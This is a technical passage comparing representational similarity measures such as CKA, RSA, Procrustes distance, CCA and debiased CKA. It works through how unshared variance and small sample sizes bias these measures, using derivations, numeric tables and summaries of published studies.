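These examples are constructed, and neither paper claims that training produces networks this lopsided. Yamins and Nayebi argue that networks with no spare units must develop matching units if the task is hard enough. To make CKA agree with that result, they first merge the duplicates and weight every distinct feature equally, which brings the score for their two networks back to 1. This correction requires knowing which features the network uses, which is harder than computing CKA.

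### How unshared variance enters RSA

RSA starts from distances between inputs. If U occupies directions that S does not, squared Euclidean distances simply add:

D_X(i, j) = D_S(i, j) + D_U(i, j)

If the directions overlap, each pair of inputs also has a cross term. When S and U are uncorrelated, the cross terms average to zero over all pairs, but they still raise or lower individual distances. The distances in X are therefore the shared distances plus terms unrelated to them. This is the one-unit problem with pairs of inputs instead of single inputs.

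Pearson RSA (the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances) can be worked out from here. Let x and x′ be the activation patterns of two inputs drawn at random in one network, and y and y′ the patterns of the same inputs in the other. As before, a squared distance is the sum of the two squared lengths minus twice the inner product. The squared lengths are uncorrelated with the inner product. The covariance of the distances across pairs is therefore a sum of two parts:

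cov(D_X, D_Y) = 2 cov(‖x‖², ‖y‖²) + 4‖Σ_XY‖²

Replacing Y with X gives the variance of D_X. The first part measures whether the same inputs lie far from the centre in both networks. Centring the rows and columns of the distance matrix removes this part, so the CKA numerator is only the second part.

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, cov(‖x‖², ‖y‖²) equals 2‖Σ_XY‖². The two parts are then equal, the covariance is 8‖Σ_XY‖², and the variances are 8‖Σ_X‖² and 8‖Σ_Y‖². Dividing by the square root of their product gives

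Pearson RSA = ‖Σ_XY‖² / (‖Σ_X‖ ‖Σ_Y‖) = CKA

So for Gaussian data and many inputs, Pearson RSA matches CKA without centring the rows and columns, and all four scores in the table of placements apply to it. The three-input example, in which CKA was 0 and the Pearson correlation was −1, is consistent with this because three inputs are not a large Gaussian sample.

### Evenly spread noise and cosine RSA

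Noise spread evenly over many directions adds nearly the same amount to every distance. With Gaussian noise of total variance B in d equal directions, the added squared distance averages 2B, and its standard deviation is √(2/d) of that average, or 14% for 100 directions and 1.4% for 10,000. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of the distances, so adding a constant to every distance doesn't change it. Only the variation around that constant can lower the score, which is why noise in 100 new directions lowers it so little.

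Cosine similarity does not subtract the mean, so it stays above zero even for unrelated representations, as it did in the three-input example. If activations are Gaussian, the squared distances in a representation with total variance A and participation ratio d have a mean of 2A and a root mean square of 2A√(1 + 2/d). Two unrelated representations with 100 equal directions each therefore have a cosine of 1/(1 + 2/100), or 0.98. All four placements of the 0.1 of unshared variance score between 0.99 and 1. A researcher who used cosine RSA on such layers would therefore report near-perfect similarity whether or not the representations were related.

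In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) studied how noise affects these scores because they wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network, by penalising similar activity. A network could lower a CKA-based penalty while keeping the reference solution in a few directions, by filling the others with irrelevant activity. As that activity grows without limit, CKA falls towards zero. (With a finite number of inputs P and a k-dimensional solution, chance correlations can keep CKA above zero, at a level of at most about √(k/P).) Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalise how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's. Adding activity cannot lower this penalty while the reference solution is still present.

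Their appendix makes a similar claim for RSA, with squared Euclidean distances and cosine comparison, and says that noise reduces the score in proportion to 1/P. This appears to be a mistake. Once the noise dominates, all distances in the noisy network are practically equal, and the cosine between the two sets of distances becomes

cosine RSA ≈ (mean of D_X) / (root mean square of D_X)

where X is the network without noise. This is what the expression in the appendix works out to, and it does not shrink as inputs are added. For a Gaussian solution it is 1/√(1 + 2/d), which is 0.58 for one dimension and 0.77 for three equal ones, with a hundred inputs or a million. It could be small only if a few inputs accounted for nearly all the distance. The evasion they describe would work against Pearson RSA, where noise has the same effect as in CKA, but not against the cosine version they analyse.

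### Rare features and rank correlation

Real activations are often far from Gaussian, and a feature such as refusal may be absent from almost every input. In the first placement, the 0.1 of unshared variance in one new direction could instead come from a feature that is on for 1% of inputs and off for the rest, independently of a Gaussian shared signal. This feature changes the distance between two inputs only if exactly one of them has it. That happens in about 2% of pairs, and it adds about 10 to their squared distances, which are normally close to 2 from the shared signal alone.

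| Measure | Gaussian feature | Feature on for 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| RSA, Spearman | about 0.78 | 0.96 |
| RSA, cosine | 0.99 | 0.84 |

CKA is the same in both columns because it depends only on covariances. Pearson RSA drops to 0.20 because the 2% of pairs with very large distances account for nearly all the variance of D_X. Spearman RSA barely falls because those pairs move to the top of the ranking and the other 98% keep their order.

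The right score depends on the purpose of the comparison. Spearman's 0.96 reflects the intact shared signal, but it would stay close to 0.96 however large the rare feature became. The low Pearson score is more useful for checking whether fine-tuning added a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a hundred.

Spearman correlation is also unaffected by any change that preserves order, such as adding a constant or taking square roots. Plain and squared Euclidean distances therefore give the same Spearman score but different Pearson scores.

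How far the measures diverge in practice depends on the data. Cloos and colleagues optimised synthetic datasets towards chosen pairs of CKA and RSA values, and found that a high score on one was compatible with a wide range of scores on the other, whether RSA used cosine or Pearson comparison. The measures agreed much better on brain data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared them across brain regions, and found that regional scores correlated at 0.99 between Pearson and Spearman RSA, and at 0.91 between Pearson RSA and CKA. CKA gave relatively higher scores to a region of lateral visual cortex and lower ones to early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's emphasis on dominant components. These correlations measure agreement on which regions score higher than others, so even two perfectly correlated measures could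 give very different values for every region.

### Correlation distance

Correlation distance divides by the length of each activation pattern, so unshared variance affects the result once when the RDMs are computed and again when they are compared.

Suppose U is noise spread evenly over many new directions, with total variance B, and ignore the small effect of subtracting each pattern's mean. The noise patterns of two different inputs have an inner product near zero, but each adds about B to the squared length of its input's pattern. The correlation r between the patterns of inputs i and j becomes

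r · ‖sᵢ‖‖sⱼ‖ / √((‖sᵢ‖² + B)(‖sⱼ‖² + B))

If all the shared patterns have the same length, every correlation shrinks by the same factor. The new distances are then a linear function of the old ones, so comparing them with either Pearson or Spearman correlation still gives 1.

If the lengths differ, correlations between weak patterns shrink more than those between strong ones, and even their order can change. Let B be 1. Two strong patterns with a squared length of 4 then go from a correlation of 0.8 to 0.64, while two weak patterns with a squared length of 0.25 go from 0.9 to 0.18. The pair that was more alike is now much less alike. Rank correlation doesn't correct for this, because the ranks have changed. With squared Euclidean distance, the same noise would have added about 2 to both distances without changing their order.

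Subtracting each pattern's mean can also hide unshared variance completely. If a fine-tuned model raises every unit in the layer by the same amount on prompts it should refuse, the correlation between any two patterns stays the same, so RSA with correlation distance gives 1. CKA and Euclidean RSA are sensitive to the shift, which adds variance in one direction, and could fall a long way. Correlation distance is unaffected only because the shift is uniform. It would change if the model raised half the units and lowered the other half by that same amount.

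## Derivations for Procrustes distance, CCA, regression and unnormalised measures

CKA squares variances, so the effect of unshared variance on it depends heavily on where that variance lies. Procrustes distance and NBS sum singular values without squaring them, so the effect on them depends only on the total unshared variance.

### Procrustes distance and NBS

Let X = S + U and Y = S again, with total variances A for S and B for U. Both measures depend on nuc(XᵀY), the sum of the singular values. U does not covary with S, so XᵀY is n times Σ_S. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, and those of Σ_S add up to A. Dividing the squared Procrustes distance by the number of inputs then gives

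P(X, Y)² / n = (A + B) + A − 2A = B

The best rotation of Y lands exactly on the copy of S inside X, and U is what remains. For NBS,

NBS(X, Y) = A / √(A · (A + B)) = √(A / (A + B))

This is the formula for the correlation between two brain signals, with total variances in place of the variances of single signals. In the refusal example it gave 0.79, which is the exact value of the NBS but not the correct value for CKA.

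If Y also has unshared variance, with total C, the squared distance per input is B + C, and NBS is A / √((A + B)(A + C)).

The table gives each measure's value for the earlier example, in which the shared signal has 100 directions with a variance of 0.01 each and X gains 0.1 of unshared variance. It repeats the CKA values for comparison.

| Measure | One new direction | 100 new directions | All 100 shared directions | One shared direction |
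|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.995 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| NBS | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Squared Procrustes distance / n | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CKA numerator / n² | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Regression, X from Y | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Regression, Y from X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Squared distance between Gram matrices / n² | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.0120 |

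NBS is easier to interpret than CKA because it depends on one ratio, B/A. But it doesn't measure how much of Y has been lost from X, since it can be 0.95 both when X still contains everything in Y and when noise has made 9% of Y unrecoverable.

One large common direction also inflates NBS much less than CKA. In the earlier example, where half the variance lay in a common direction and the other half in 50 directions that the other side lacked, CKA was 0.98, while NBS is 0.5, the fraction of variance that the two sides share. The bounds that Harvey and colleagues derive on NBS for a given CKA are very loose. For two representations with 100 directions each, a CKA of 0.7 allows any NBS from 0.08 to 1.

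Cloos and colleagues optimised synthetic data against recordings from a monkey's frontal eye field to find which combinations of CKA and angular Procrustes similarity were attainable. A high angular Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

The angular Procrustes distance, whose cosine is NBS, reacts most strongly to small amounts of unshared variance. Its tangent is √(B/A), so the angle is 45° when unshared and shared variance are equal, 17.5° when the unshared part is a tenth of the shared part, and 5.7° when it is a hundredth, where NBS is 0.995. For small U, the angle is proportional to the amplitude of U, and 1 − NBS is proportional to its variance. If U lies in new directions, 1 − CKA is proportional to the square of the variance. The angle is therefore good for detecting early drift between checkpoints, although it is just as sensitive to small amounts of noise.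 *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses the angle as the distance between networks.

### Regression in both directions

The best linear prediction of X from Y is S, and the error is U. This gives

R²(X from Y) = A / (A + B)

which is 0.91 wherever U lies. In the opposite direction, the location matters. If U lies only in new directions, a linear map can ignore them and recover S perfectly. If U overlaps the shared directions, the map can only recover part of each. For a shared direction with signal variance λᵢ and unshared variance νᵢ, the recoverable fraction is λᵢ / (λᵢ + νᵢ), and the score is the average of these fractions weighted by λᵢ:

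R²(Y from X) = (1/A) · Σᵢ λᵢ² / (λᵢ + νᵢ)

When the noise is spread evenly, every direction loses 9% of its signal. If all the noise is in one direction, that direction loses 91%, but it carried only a hundredth of the total signal, so the score is 0.99.

This asymmetry shows which representation has the unshared variance. If X predicts Y perfectly but Y predicts X poorly, X has everything in Y plus something that Y lacks. Williams and colleagues nonetheless count the asymmetry against regression, because a distance should be the same in both directions.

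This resolves the ambiguity of the three fine-tunes that all had a CKA of about 0.7 with their base model:

- The fine-tune that lost a feature predicts only 58% of the base model's variance, and the base model predicts all of the fine-tune's.
- The fine-tune that gained a feature predicts all of the base model's variance, and the base model predicts 63% of the fine-tune's.
- With reweighting, both scores are 1.

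The two scores are less informative when both are below 1. Both are 0.91 when noise is spread over all the shared directions of X, and also when each network has gained a feature of variance 0.1 in a new direction. The new features give each network something the other lacks, whereas the noise only makes Y harder to recover, without giving it anything of its own.

Kornblith and colleagues show that the R² of regression is an average of the squared canonical correlations from CCA, each weighted by the variance that its direction carries in the target. Swapping target and predictor changes these weights and therefore the score. Unlike CCA, which doesn't weight by variance, CKA uses the variances of both representations.

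### What CCA ignores, and what it pays

If X has one new direction, each of Y's 100 directions still has a perfect counterpart in X. All 100 canonical correlations are 1, so their average, the CCA score, is also 1. The new direction has no counterpart in Y and is left out of the average, so the score is 1 whether that direction carries a millionth of X's variance or nearly all of it.

The same rule prevents CCA from detecting a lost feature. If we count only directions that have some variance, the fine-tune that lost a feature has two directions left. Both match directions in the base model, so CCA is 1, as it is for the other two fine-tunes.

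CCA does drop when each side has directions that the other lacks. Suppose X and Y share 100 directions and each has another 100 of its own. CCA averages 100 ones and 100 zeros, which gives 0.5. The score is still 0.5 if the unshared directions carry only a billionth of the variance, whereas CKA, NBS and both regression scores would be practically 1. In the example with a dominant common direction, only one of the 51 directions matches, so CCA gives 0.02, although the two sides share half their variance.

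CCA also stops working when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, as explained in an earlier section. Regression fails for the same reason, since such a layer can normally predict anything.

### The variance cut-off in SVCCA

SVCCA is meant to fix this by discarding small principal components before running CCA. Raghu and colleagues motivate this step with an example of three representations. The smallest has 50 directions. The other two each contain the same 50 directions plus 150 more, which are noise in one and useful in the other. CCA gives the same result whether the smallest is compared with one or the other. Raghu and colleagues argue that keeping only enough components to explain 99% of the variance distinguishes the two cases.

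SVCCA's truncation step distinguishes the two large representations only if the noise is small. It then keeps 50 components of one and 200 of the other. The score is still 1 for both, because each comparison averages over the smaller set, which has 50 directions. A researcher would have to look at the number of components kept to see the difference.

Large unshared variance causes a different problem. The cut-off is a percentage of the total, so unshared variance raises the bar that shared components must clear. In the example with 100 shared directions, let the variances be very slightly unequal, so that both layers rank the directions in the same order. X then gains one new direction of increasing size:

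| Unshared variance (shared total = 1) | Shared directions that X keeps | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 90 | 0.99 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 |

At 90, the cut has removed 91 of the 100 shared directions from X, but the score is still 0.90 because it is now an average over only ten directions. At 99, the new direction alone explains 99% of the variance of X, so it is the only component left and SVCCA is 0. Plain CCA would be 1 in every row, because X always contains all of Y.

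These are extreme amounts, but small features fall below the cut with much less unshared variance. If the smallest shared feature carries 2% of the shared variance, it falls below the cut once the unshared variance equals the shared variance. A feature that matters on only a few prompts is likely to carry little of the shared variance.

A different threshold would change these numbers but not remove the effect. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on convolutional image classifiers, and SVCCA failed to match corresponding layers across networks at any of them.

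### The scale problem of unnormalised measures

The table makes the unnormalised measures look attractive. The CKA numerator ignores unshared variance altogether, and Procrustes distance returns exactly the amount that X gained. The normalised versions lose this property when they rescale each side. Harvey and colleagues write CKA in a form that shows the step:

CKA(X, Y) = 1 − ½ ‖ K/‖K‖ − L/‖L‖ ‖²

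One new direction of variance 0.1 increases ‖K‖ by a factor of √2. Dividing by ‖K‖ then shrinks every shared direction in X to 71% of its value in Y, even though those directions are identical before the division.

Leaving out the division makes the score depend on overall activation size. If X = cS, so that X is just Y multiplied by c, then

P(X, Y)² / n = (c − 1)² · A

Making all of X's activations 32% larger gives the same Procrustes distance as adding 0.1 of unshared variance. Scaling the activations by c multiplies the CKA numerator by c², so here it grows by 73%. Larger activations can also offset the loss of shared directions. If X loses half of the 100 shared directions and its activations in the other half grow by 41%, the CKA numerator stays at 0.010.

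This matters in practice because activation scale can differ between layers and drift during training. Kornblith and colleagues found differences in feature scale between the self-attention and feed-forward parts of Transformers. They also measured how much normalisation helps in matching layers. They trained ten copies of a convolutional image classifier from different starting weights, then used each measure to find, for every layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another. The most similar layer was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time with CKA, 22.2% with the CKA numerator, 45.4% with linear regression and 15.1% with the best variant of CCA or SVCCA.

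The figure for the numerator is probably low because a layer with large activations has a large inner product with almost every layer, so it scores highest whether or not it is the corresponding one. This is a reason to avoid unnormalised measures when comparing different layers. It is a weaker reason when comparing the same layer in a base model and a fine-tune, where the scales may be close. Matching layers also tests only whether a measure can tell layers apart, and a measure can pass that test while giving misleading values for a single pair. In Transformers, where all layers had the same width, all the measures tested did reasonably well.

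Some measures that include a normalising step still depend on scale. Williams and colleagues define a family of distances that runs from a version of CCA to angular Procrustes distance. A parameter α controls how far the method equalises the components before comparing them. A component of length s (the square root of n times its variance) gets the new length

αs + (1 − α)

At α = 0.5, components with lengths 10 and 1 become 5.5 and 1, so some of the difference remains. If all activations are 100 times larger, the new lengths are 500.5 and 50.5, almost the original ratio. If they are 100 times smaller, the new lengths are 0.55 and 0.505, which are nearly equal. The same α therefore gives a measure close to Procrustes distance for a layer with large activations and close to CCA for a layer with small ones.

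### Centred kernel distance

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study an unnormalised counterpart of CKA. The centred kernel distance (CKD) divides each Gram matrix by the number of units in its layer, p for X and q for Y, and takes the distance between the results:

CKD(X, Y)² = ‖K/p − L/q‖² / n²

For two layers of equal width, substituting X = S + U and Y = S gives

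p² · CKD² = 2⟨Σ_S, Σ_U⟩ + ‖Σ_U‖²

This is the last row of the table. It is also the amount by which U increases the squared norm of Σ_X in the divisor of CKA, so CKD orders the four placements as CKA does. CKD still depends on how concentrated the unshared variance is, even without the normalisation. Procrustes distance avoids that dependence because it doesn't square the variances.

CKD removes the influence of the shared signal when U lies in new directions. One new direction with a variance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to p² · CKD² whether the shared signal has one direction or a thousand. CKA would be 0.995 in one case and 0.30 in the other. A dominant common direction doesn't obscure differences in CKD either, because it cancels in the subtraction. But there is no natural standard for judging whether a value such as 0.01 is large or small.

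Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpret the distance in terms of linear readouts. They assign each input a random target value and fit a linear readout to predict these targets from each network's activity, with a penalty on large weights. The squared difference between the two readouts, averaged over many random targets, is the squared distance between the Gram matrices, up to a constant. Under this penalty, each direction contributes to the readout in proportion to its variance, so a new direction of variance 0.1 has ten times the influence of a shared direction of variance 0.01. If the penalty applies to the readout's activity instead of its weights, all directions contribute equally, and the normalised comparison becomes CCA.

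They also prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small average difference between readouts, but the reverse is guaranteed only when the variance lies in few directions. In the table's example, spreading the unshared variance over 100 new directions leaves the squared Procrustes distance at 0.10 but cuts the squared distance between Gram matrices from 0.0100 to 0.0001. However, the result concerns random targets, while the later layers of a trained network read out particular features, so a difference that hardly affects the average target may still determine whether a model refuses a request.

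CKD is convenient for a series of checkpoints because it satisfies the triangle inequality and the checkpoints can be mapped to points in Euclidean space whose distances are exactly the CKD values. With Procrustes distance, such a map is only approximate. Squared CKD also has an unbiased estimator, unlike CKA and squared Procrustes distance. Xiong and colleagues chose to study CKD because its structure makes the statistical analysis tractable. They do not claim that it is new or better than the alternatives, and they name its sensitivity to scale as a limitation. Multiplying all activations by c adds (c² − 1)² · ‖Σ_S‖² to p² · CKD², so activations that are 41% larger have the same effect as the new direction of variance 0.1.

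CKD also depends on layer width. If one layer is an exact copy of another plus an equal number of silent units, p doubles and K stays the same, so CKD is no longer zero. The silent units do not change CKA or Procrustes distance. Dividing by the number of units makes sense for brain recordings, where the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population. It also causes no problem when a fine-tuned model has the same width as its base model, but it complicates comparisons between architectures.

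## What changes when inputs are few

The formulas so far describe the score a measure would give with unlimited inputs, where unrelated units have a correlation of exactly zero. With 1,000 prompts, two unrelated units typically have a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative. CKA squares these correlations before adding them up, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. Two layers of 4,096 units have 16.8 million pairs, and the total from chance correlations can be larger than the total from what the layers really share.

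### Why unrelated layers look alike

The excess comes from the diagonal of each layer's Gram matrix. Suppose both layers contain only independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. A diagonal entry K(i, i) is a sum of 4,096 squares, so it is close to 4,096. An off-diagonal entry, which compares two different prompts, averages 0 with a standard deviation of 64.

In the CKA numerator, the 1,000 products of diagonal entries are each about 4,096² and sum to 16.8 billion. The off-diagonal products average zero. In the divisor, ‖K‖² contains the same 16.8 billion from the diagonal, plus 999,000 squared off-diagonal entries that average about 4,096 and add 4.1 billion. CKA is therefore 16.8/20.9, or 0.80, for two layers with nothing in common.

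For n inputs and layers of p and q units, all large, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the general formula for such random matrices:

CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/p)(1 + n/q))

The table applies it to two layers of equal width.

| Inputs | 100 units | 1,000 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
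| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

As the layers get wider, both Gram matrices approach a multiple of the identity matrix, and CKA approaches 1.

### How added noise can raise the score

Real layers have correlated units, so their width overstates the problem. For Gaussian activations with total variances t_X and t_Y, averaging the numerator and the divisor's terms over random samples of n inputs gives

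CKA ≈ (‖Σ_XY‖² + t_X t_Y / n) / √((‖Σ_X‖² + t_X² / n)(‖Σ_Y‖² + t_Y² / n))

When inputs are few, the large-sample formula needs extra terms in 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. These terms appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and they depend on total variance, which includes the variance that only one network has. Unshared variance can therefore raise the score.

The two fine-tunes each kept the base model's 12 units of variance and gained a different feature of variance 7. Both layers now also gain independent noise, spread evenly over 4,000 new directions.

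| Noise variance in each layer | CKA, unlimited prompts | CKA, 1,000 prompts | CKA, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 190 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 1,900 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

With unlimited prompts, the noise eventually destroys the similarity. With 100 prompts, the same noise makes the two layers look nearly identical.

A researcher can find out how much of a score is due to chance by shuffling the rows of one representation, so that each prompt's pattern in one network is paired with a random prompt's pattern in the other. The average CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

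√(d_X d_Y) / (n − 1)

where d_X and d_Y are the participation ratios of the recorded activations. With 1,000 prompts and a participation ratio of 50 on each side, the chance level is only 0.05, whether the layers have 100 units or 10,000. Layers in which a few directions dominate are much less exposed to this bias than the random matrices suggest.

Pearson and Spearman RSA don't have this problem, since they compare only pairs of different inputs. Their average over all shuffles is exactly zero.

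### Debiased CKA

The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Setting the diagonals of K and L to zero gives K̃ and L̃, and an estimator by Song and colleagues replaces the CKA numerator with

H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n−2)] / (n(n−3))

Here 1 is a column of ones. The first term adds up the products for pairs of different inputs. The other two do the centring without bringing the diagonal back in through the row and column means. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)).

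Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, while biased CKA ranges from 0 to 1. For unrelated representations, debiased CKA varies around zero, so about half its values are negative. A negative value doesn't mean that the networks represent the inputs in opposite ways.

The name is slightly inaccurate, because H is unbiased but the ratio is not. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in general if the units are also a random sample. In their example, every unit of one network has the same response. Each unit of the other has that response with probability π and an uncorrelated one otherwise. The true CKA is π / √(π² + (1 − π)²), which is not a polynomial in π. The average of any estimate from a finite number of units is a polynomial in π, so it can't equal the true CKA for every π.

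Sampling units also causes an error in the opposite direction, which debiased CKA does not correct. If two recordings each sample 200 units from the same large population with a participation ratio of 300, the true CKA is 1, but the approximation by Chun and colleagues puts the debiased score at about 0.40. They found the same effect in monkeys when they compared separate sets of electrodes from one brain region. Their own estimator, which also removes the products of each unit with itself, stayed close to 1. The error matters for brain recordings and for researchers who keep only a random subset of a layer's units, but not when the question concerns one particular layer and all its units are available.

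### Tests on random numbers and brain recordings

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a fixed random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with random matrices that had the same number of inputs but between 10 and 250,000 units. Standard CKA rose with the number of units, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

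According to their abstract, independent random data can drive standard CKA to its maximum. This happens only when both layers are wide. If one layer has 1,024 units, the formula gives 0.07 when the other has 10 units, 0.50 when it has 1,024, and at most 0.71 however wide it becomes.

Another experiment compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. Three people had fMRI scans for 720 images, with an average of 997 measurement points in the primary visual cortex. Another three had magnetic recordings (MEG) from 39 sensors for 1,854 images. Each comparison used the real recordings, the same recordings with the images shuffled, and random numbers in an array of the same shape.

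Standard CKA was high for random numbers. For fMRI it was only slightly higher with the real image order than with the shuffled one, and for MEG there was no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. Only the debiased version reproduced the known pattern in which early visual regions resemble early network layers and later regions resemble later layers. It showed no similarity for the MEG data, which Murphy and colleagues attribute to their preprocessing and the weak signal.

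Standard CKA gave shuffled recordings different scores from random numbers, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that it also detects a general pattern typical of brain responses. The chance-level formula offers a simpler explanation, because shuffling leaves a recording's participation ratio unchanged, while independent random numbers of the same shape have a much higher one. Murphy and colleagues also tried matching the mean and standard deviation of every measurement point, but this would not remove the difference in participation ratio, because the random points would still be uncorrelated.

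### Different versions of CKA on the same noisy data

Many papers report "CKA" without naming the estimator. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 distinct versions of CKA in five code repositories. The versions differ in the kernel (linear or one that emphasises nearby inputs), in whether they return a score or an angle, and in the estimator. A third estimator, besides the standard and debiased ones, centres the Gram matrices and then drops the diagonal. Its bias shrinks as the inverse square of the number of inputs.

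To compare the versions, Cloos and colleagues generated ten Gaussian datasets with 40 inputs and 20 units, with variances that decay exponentially from 10 to 0.1. They compared each dataset with copies of itself with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 10. The versions gave clearly different curves as the noise grew, and no single rescaling converts one curve into another. An angle can be converted back into a score, but Cloos and colleagues know of no simple way to get the debiased score from the standard one.

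For their design, the finite-sample formula gives roughly these values for linear CKA:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Standard CKA, 40 inputs | CKA, unlimited inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Debiased CKA should lie near the last column on average, though with 40 inputs a single value can be far from it. The standard score levels off at about 0.24, so a very noisy copy and an unrelated dataset get about the same score. The bias is already large even though these layers have only half as many units as inputs.

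### How many prompts a comparison needs

Removing bias doesn't make an estimate precise. For the squared centred kernel distance (CKD²), which compares Gram matrices without normalising them, Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of an unbiased estimator. With n inputs and p and q sampled units, let ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q. Then

variance ≤ C · (CKD² · ε + ε²)

The rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so natural images or varied prompts don't require exponentially more samples than simple stimuli. It also improves as the representations become more alike. When CKD² is near zero, only the ε² term is left and the standard error falls in proportion to ε, whereas for clearly different representations it falls with the square root of ε. Reaching the same absolute accuracy should therefore take fewer prompts for neighbouring checkpoints than for unrelated models.

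Xiong and colleagues recommend roughly as many inputs as units. For two layers of 4,096 units, going from 1,000 to 4,096 prompts halves ε, and unlimited prompts would reduce the remaining ε by only a third. This calculation treats the units as a sample from a larger population. If only these two layers matter, the unit terms no longer apply and more prompts keep reducing ε.

The bound does not give a minimum number of prompts, because Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible C. They suggest estimating the error by resampling inputs and units together, except when the distance is close to zero, because the estimate then becomes unreliable. The bound also doesn't apply to CKA. In their simulations, the way CKA's variance changed with the number of inputs and units differed greatly between settings.

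For linear CKA, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) reports that 10,000 diverse images are enough to estimate the similarity of two vision models on a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. This sample size is a useful guide for broad comparisons but not for rare features. If one prompt in a thousand triggers a refusal, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none, and no estimator can correct for their absence.

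### The most exposed comparisons

The bias is largest in studies that use few prompts, wide layers and a single vector per prompt. The best-documented case concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. One test compares language models with vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with one vector per item. The ratio of units to inputs ranges from 0.19 to 8. At a ratio of 8, two unrelated Gaussian layers would have a CKA of 0.89.

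Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated this test with 204 pairs of models. For each pair they shuffled the items and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, τ. They then rescaled the observed score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. Following the original study, they reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. That adds a second bias, since deeper models offer more chances for a high score. They therefore took the same maximum after every shuffle.

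The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether the two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours, and that measure's chance level is about 0.01 at any width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the result weakens the case for global convergence but doesn't refute it.

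Subtracting a chance level also works for unshared variance when the two layers have the same participation ratio, as they do in the fine-tune example. With a noise variance of 190 and 100 prompts, CKA is 0.893 and shuffled scores average 0.802. Using that average as τ gives a corrected score of 0.46, the value for unlimited prompts. If the participation ratios differ, the corrected score is too low.

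Having few inputs can also distort comparisons across training. If a layer's participation ratio rises from one checkpoint to the next, the standard CKA score expected by chance rises too, which can look like a convergence that didn't happen.

Treating every token as a separate input increases n, but tokens from the same prompt are not independent. Debiased CKA removes only the comparison of each row with itself, so similar patterns at neighbouring tokens can still inflate the score. Shuffling tokens individually would hide this inflation because it breaks up the prompts. Gröger and colleagues note that shuffles of grouped data must preserve the groups.

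## Controlled experiments with synthetic data and small networks

The formulas take variances as given, so they don't determine whether the features that matter for a task carry much of the variance. That has to be measured, which is hard in a large model because nobody has a full list of its features. Several groups have therefore used artificial data and small networks, where they know which features each representation contains.

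### Turning noise into a brain recording

Cloos and colleagues optimised synthetic data to resemble a brain recording, rather than scoring a finished model against one. They started with Gaussian noise of the same shape as the recording and repeatedly changed it in whatever direction raised the similarity score, until the score was close to 1. During the optimisation, they measured how well a linear classifier could decode a task variable from the synthetic data, and how much of each principal component of the recording a linear regression could recover from the same data.

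They used the five monkey datasets from their perturbation test. In two of them, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue, and the classifier had to identify which one was cued. In the others, it had to identify the direction of a reach, the category of an object, or whether an image showed a texture or noise.

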